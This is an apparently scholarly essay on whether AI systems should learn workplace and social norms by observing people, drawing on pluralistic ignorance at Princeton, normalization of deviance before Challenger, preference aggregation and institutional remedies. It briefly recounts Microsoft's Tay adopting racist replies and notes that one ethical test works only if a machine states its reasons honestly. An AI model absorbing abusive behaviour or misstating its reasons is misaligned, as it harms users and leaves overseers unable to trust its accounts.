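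Arnold and Scheutz (2023) are also sceptical about human feedback. They ask how many comparisons a model would need to learn what "show her some respect" requires, and point out that people may disagree or find both options equally bad. But a language model has read many explanations of why traffic lights exist, so it doesn't have to learn their purpose from comparisons alone. It may still not act on that purpose when the wording of a rule conflicts with it.

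Arnold and Scheutz propose combining learning from data with explicit concepts that people can question and change. If a shop manager tells a cleaning robot that an aisle is unsafe because of an unusual spill, the robot should adjust at once, without first trying to mop it. It should also be able to explain why it stopped cleaning there. They support this design with imagined cases, not an experiment. Its main advantage is that people can inspect the norm, which they can't do with the support assistant or a skilled employee's intuition.

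A firm can state the purpose of a norm, but not every exception to it. The best available test of whether a person or a machine has captured the norm is therefore a new case in which following it would defeat its purpose. For example, staff may be expected to wait for the account manager's answer so that clients get a consistent message. If she has left and nobody has replaced her, waiting no longer serves that purpose, and a newcomer who understands the norm finds out who is now responsible for the client.

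The test also needs cases in which an exception only seems to apply. Arnold and Scheutz draw on a 1957 study by sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza of how offenders justify themselves, for instance by arguing that nobody got hurt or that they had a higher duty. A client who wants a discount might tell the firm's agent that the account manager would surely approve, since the rule is meant to keep clients happy. An agent that can only apply the rule's wording would refuse the discount for the wrong reason, and one that accepts any appeal to the rule's purpose would grant it.

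## When the observed norm is the wrong one to learn

Knowing what a norm is for helps people see when to break it, but some norms are not worth following at all. Suppose the firm's staff never pass on complaints from small clients, and tease anyone who does. A machine that learned this norm perfectly, including its strength and its exceptions, would not pass on those complaints either.

The objection to learning norms by observation runs roughly as follows:

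1. Observation shows a learner what the members of a group do, avoid and punish.
2. From this the learner can work out which rules the group follows.
3. Some of these rules are wrong, and some are rules that most members privately dislike.
4. A machine that follows such a rule acts wrongly, or does what the members don't want.
5. Therefore a machine can learn a group's norms perfectly and still be badly aligned.

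Few people would deny the third premise, and the conclusion follows. The open questions are how often a learner will meet such rules, whether it can recognise them, and what it should do instead.

### From "is" to "ought"

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) makes the stronger claim that no amount of observation can show what is right. Philosophers call it the naturalistic fallacy to infer what people ought to do from premises that only describe what they do. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives the example that dishonesty isn't ethical just because few people are honest.

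Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from people on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft shut it down after it replied in kind. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians turned out better because they kept to the right, and it learned to do the same. But as Kim and colleagues point out, it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair behaved well because of which pedestrians it learned from, and choosing them required a standard that couldn't come from their behaviour.

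Kim and colleagues accept that the argument becomes valid with the added premise that machines ought to have the values people show in their behaviour. But that premise needs a justification, and it looks false. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) adds that the premise is self-defeating, since people don't want the values they observe in others. Learning only from professional ethicists wouldn't help much, because their intuitions about cases seem as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

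A weaker premise is harder to dismiss: a machine ought to follow a group's norms unless it has a good enough reason not to. That premise is enough to justify following most office norms. At the firm, writing to a client at ten in the morning is wrong only because colleagues rely on each other to wait. A machine can learn most of what it needs in this case by observing the firm, but the premise that it should respect what people rely on doesn't come from observation. The objection therefore counts only against learning from observation alone.

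Kim and colleagues need observation too. In their scheme, an ethical principle implies a statement that must be true if an action is to be permissible, and observation helps to test whether it is true. One of their principles, generalization, applies to plans of the form "if reasons C apply, do A". A plan passes only if the person can rationally believe that the following is possible:

everyone acts on the plan, and C still applies to her, and she does A.

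A shoplifter plans to take what he wants whenever he can get away with it. If everyone did that, shops would tighten their security and his plan would fail. How shopkeepers would react is a question of fact, and a machine could ask them. An ambulance driver might use the siren on every trip because it gets her there sooner. If all ambulances did so and other drivers stopped giving way, the siren would no longer save her time.

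Kim and colleagues also require a machine to choose the action with the greatest expected benefit to everyone affected, among those their other principles allow. In some places, drivers pull out into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere the same move would cause accidents. Under this principle, a machine should pull out in the first case and wait in the second, so it has to know how local drivers behave.

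But the verdicts depend on how someone describes her reasons. An employee who writes early "whenever being first will win the client's thanks" fails the generalization test, because not everybody can be first. An employee who writes early "when the client is about to miss a deadline and nobody can reach the account manager" probably passes. Kim and colleagues ask for the most general reasons that the person takes to justify the action, but this would work for a machine only if it stated its reasons honestly. They also don't defend their principles at length, so the scheme will not persuade anyone who rejects those principles.

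### Drinking at Princeton

In a 1993 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, Princeton students from all four years rated how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought others were. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that the students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. Students as a group can't be less comfortable than their own average. Psychologists call this kind of error pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge each other's views in the same direction.

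A 1986 study by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice also describe, shows how large the error can be. Students chose one of five statements to describe their own view of drinking, and one to describe the general attitude on campus. Almost two thirds said that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose one of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one for the campus.

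A machine observing Princeton students would have seen them drinking and hardly anyone objecting. It could have correctly inferred a norm, by Bicchieri's definition, because the students followed what they believed others did and approved of. But it would have been wrong to infer that they liked the norm. Inverse reinforcement learning is prone to this mistake because it would attribute the drinking to a taste for drinking unless its model included social pressure. Asking students what others on campus thought wouldn't have corrected the error, because the students also believed that others liked the norm. To detect it, the machine would have had to ask each student privately about her own view and compare the answers with what students believed about each other.

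Schroeder and Prentice tested what happens when students learn about the misperception. In their first weeks at Princeton, 452 students attended a discussion about alcohol. About half discussed the misperception, and the rest discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered questions about their drinking. Those who had discussed the misperception reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

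The two groups had nearly the same share of non-drinkers, so the difference came from students who drank. By then, students in both groups also had a more accurate idea of how comfortable their peers were with drinking, and discussing the misperception had no detectable effect on that accuracy. Schroeder and Prentice therefore think the discussion changed how binding the norm felt more than it changed what students thought the norm was.

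This evidence is fairly weak. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the students reported their own drinking. The researchers also assigned whole residential groups to a discussion but analysed the students individually, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought others were, but they didn't exactly oppose it. At the start, these 143 students rated their own comfort at 6.98 on a scale from 1 to 11, slightly above the midpoint, and the average student's at 7.76.

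The same kind of error can sustain much worse norms. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes a survey from around 1930 in which most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities. Yet they consistently voted to exclude minority candidates, because each believed that most of the others objected. A machine that learned from those votes would have learned to discriminate, even though most of the voters didn't want to.

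### Warning signs at NASA

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard because the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, failed. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a forecast of 22°F (−5.5°C) for the night before prompted a conference call about whether to launch. Engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

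After a long study of the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the decision to launch Challenger as a case of the "normalization of deviance", a process in which departures from a standard gradually become part of how an organisation works (*The Challenger Launch Decision*, 1996). Many people concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly taken the risk, but according to Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's findings, nobody broke any rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk.

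Trouble with the O-rings began in the late 1970s. Engineers couldn't observe the seals during a flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what went wrong and fixed it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one fix, a heat-resistant putty added as an extra sealant. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Each time a sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched again. Reviewers compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard for acceptable damage moved without anyone deciding to move it very far.

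Standards can slip a long way without any single review looking reckless. Suppose reviewers accept 10% more damage at each review than at the last. After 24 reviews, the limit would be almost ten times the original (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.85).

The safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

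A machine that watched these reviews would have learned that engineers report damage to the seals, explain it and then launch. It would have seen few sanctions for launching, and the prescribed procedures would have confirmed what it had learned. It could have scored very well on normative competence. Yet it would have learned the kind of norm Vaughan describes in organisations. Times Higher Education quotes her as saying, "Behaviour that outsiders see as objectively deviant can become normal and acceptable".

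Private interviews would have exposed the error at Princeton, but they would have helped less at NASA because, on Vaughan's account, most insiders sincerely believed that the risk was acceptable. The machine would have needed the original standard and the reason for every change to it. Loosening a standard isn't always a mistake, since engineers may learn that a part tolerates more damage than they first assumed. Vaughan also studied a case already known to have ended in disaster, and organisations where standards loosened harmlessly attract less attention. A machine could show that the standard had changed by comparing today's limit with the first one, but judging whether the change was justified would take engineering knowledge.

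### Whose behaviour counts

A machine could have treated the groups at Princeton and NASA as each having one norm, but many groups are divided. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes results showing that no single objective can satisfy everyone when people's aims conflict, so a learner that reports one norm for a divided group has to favour some members over others. Averaging can hide this choice, as it did when Oliveira and colleagues learned one reward function for each cultural group.

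A traditional answer is to add up what each person wants. If U₁(x) is how good an outcome x is for the first person, and so on, then the machine should maximise

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where the weights w say how much each person counts. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a machine must choose this way if it and all the people satisfy standard axioms of rational choice and it respects every unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal.

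Suppose the machine at the firm could forward clients' questions to staff at any hour. Ten employees would each gain 1 from this, and two with small children would each lose 4. If everyone's gains and losses count equally, the total is +2, and the machine should forward the questions. If those of the two parents count double, the total is −6, and it shouldn't. Watching the staff wouldn't show which weights are right.

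Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that giving everyone's views equal weight can do harm when deciding what counts as harmful. If most of the people who label training data don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, the system will learn to miss them too. Developers could instead ask the people whom the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. When people seriously disagree, developers could even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. But this gives everyone a veto, so a firm that used it for ordinary matters, such as how to queue for coffee, might never settle on a rule.

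Powerful or outspoken members also distort the evidence. Miller reviews research on prisons in which guards and inmates both thought their peers more hostile to the other side than they were. The hardliners in each group were likely to see themselves as its spokesmen, and the others took the hardliners' views as typical. Suppose two strict employees at the firm each write 30 messages about its rules, and the ten relaxed ones write two each. A machine that counts messages would find 75% of them strict, although 83% of the staff are relaxed. Counting each person once would correct this unless the relaxed employees have learned to sound strict when the partners can read their messages.

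### When the learner becomes part of the evidence

A machine that acts on a norm changes what everyone else sees. Miller points out that people who hide their real opinions because they misjudge the group then mislead others about what the group thinks. A machine could mislead people in the same way, even without an opinion to hide. Among the Princeton students, men's private attitudes to drinking moved over time towards what they wrongly believed the average student thought. An assistant that kept telling newcomers everyone was comfortable with drinking might have helped to make this true.

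Suppose employees abandon a rule for handling mail once they see it followed in fewer than 70% of cases. They now follow it only 60% of the time, so the rule is about to disappear. Then the firm installs a machine that handles 40% of the mail and always follows the rule. The rate everyone sees rises to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 100% = 76%, and the rule survives. If the machine later learns from the same mail, it treats its own behaviour as evidence that people want the rule.

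There is little evidence that this happens in real organisations. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated orchard, learners established norms that nobody had held at the start, but the agents had no human colleagues. *Constructive Alignment* cites studies in which working with AI changed people's self-confidence and the way they communicate, which makes entrenchment plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. A firm could easily reduce the risk by excluding the machine's messages from the data it learns from, although messages from employees who have copied it would remain.

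A machine could also weaken a norm. If it collected employees' opinions privately and reported that nine of twelve would gladly drop a rule, the rule might end within a week, much as the discussions at Princeton seem to have loosened the drinking norm. Employees might welcome that, but someone with the authority should decide whether the machine may run such polls.

### Limits, reviews, roles and institutions

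The most direct remedy is to set fixed limits that no local norm can override. The machine at the firm, for example, might be barred from hiding a danger from a client, whatever the staff do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes a similar system, which takes direction from the people it works for within objective constraints. It also discusses who has the right to choose the principles, and on what basis. A fixed limit on damage to the O-rings would have stopped the drift at NASA, but it would also have stopped launches when engineers had good reasons to revise the limit.

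Fixed limits leave nearly everything that happens within them to tacit norms. A norm of ignoring small clients' complaints, for example, might break none of those limits. Kim and colleagues raise the related problem that if a system learns norms from observation within ethical constraints, we still have to ask what justifies those norms.

Firms can also have the machine write out the rules it has learned, as inverse constitutional AI does for choices between answers, and ask people to review them. This takes reviewers' time and works only if they can see what is wrong. At the firm, a partner who read "do not pass on complaints from small clients" might be ashamed enough to change it. At NASA, people repeatedly reviewed the evidence and accepted it. Outside reviewers would be better placed to object, but they would miss whatever the wording left out, such as how strong a rule is and which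 exceptions everyone takes for granted. Showing how many members privately support each rule would help, because an unpopular habit may otherwise gain authority from being written down.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. People's choices are then evidence about the standards rather than the system's target. A good assistant, they suggest, remains uncertain about what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know which option is better when the choice is hard, and lets the person's values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to harm someone on the person's behalf.

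At the firm, the small clients would have a say in what an assistant that handles their mail should do, and they would be unlikely to agree that it should ignore their complaints. This is the main advantage over learning from the staff, whose behaviour doesn't show what the clients would have accepted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree more easily on standards for a role than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

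Negotiation takes time, and people with more power can get better terms. People who have adapted to an oppressive norm may also agree to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this problem against relying on preferences, but their own proposal doesn't fully escape it. For cases where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the standards that people would hypothetically agree to, or letting each party use its own system if this does little harm to others. A hypothetical agreement saves time, but the machine has to guess its terms, and a guess based on how the staff behave would bring back the original difficulty. The negotiators also settle only general standards, so how these apply to a particular message remains tacit.

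Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell put more weight on institutions that openly state which conduct is acceptable, as courts and legislatures do. For AI agents, they propose new bodies whose members sit on citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who takes part. Each body would publish a written standard and worked examples, and answer agents' questions about new cases.

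In one of their scenarios, a local politician urges a retailer's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A trade association could set up a body whose standard is to ignore political pressure. If the politician instead alleges that the supplier treats its workers unfairly, the agent could ask the body, which might put the question to a jury. An institution can also change a norm in one step. When a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, a machine that consults the law can comply at once, while one that only watches drivers must wait until enough of them wear belts.

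These bodies would be expensive to set up and might be too slow for an agent that handles thousands of messages a day. Hadfield and colleagues also want agents to help enforce the norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that ignore court orders. This would make good decisions more effective, but it would also spread bad ones quickly. NASA's reviews were also official decisions about what was acceptable, so an institution needs enough independence to disagree with the people whose work it judges. It can answer only the questions that reach it, so the machine at the firm would still have to notice that an unanswered complaint from a small client is worth asking about.
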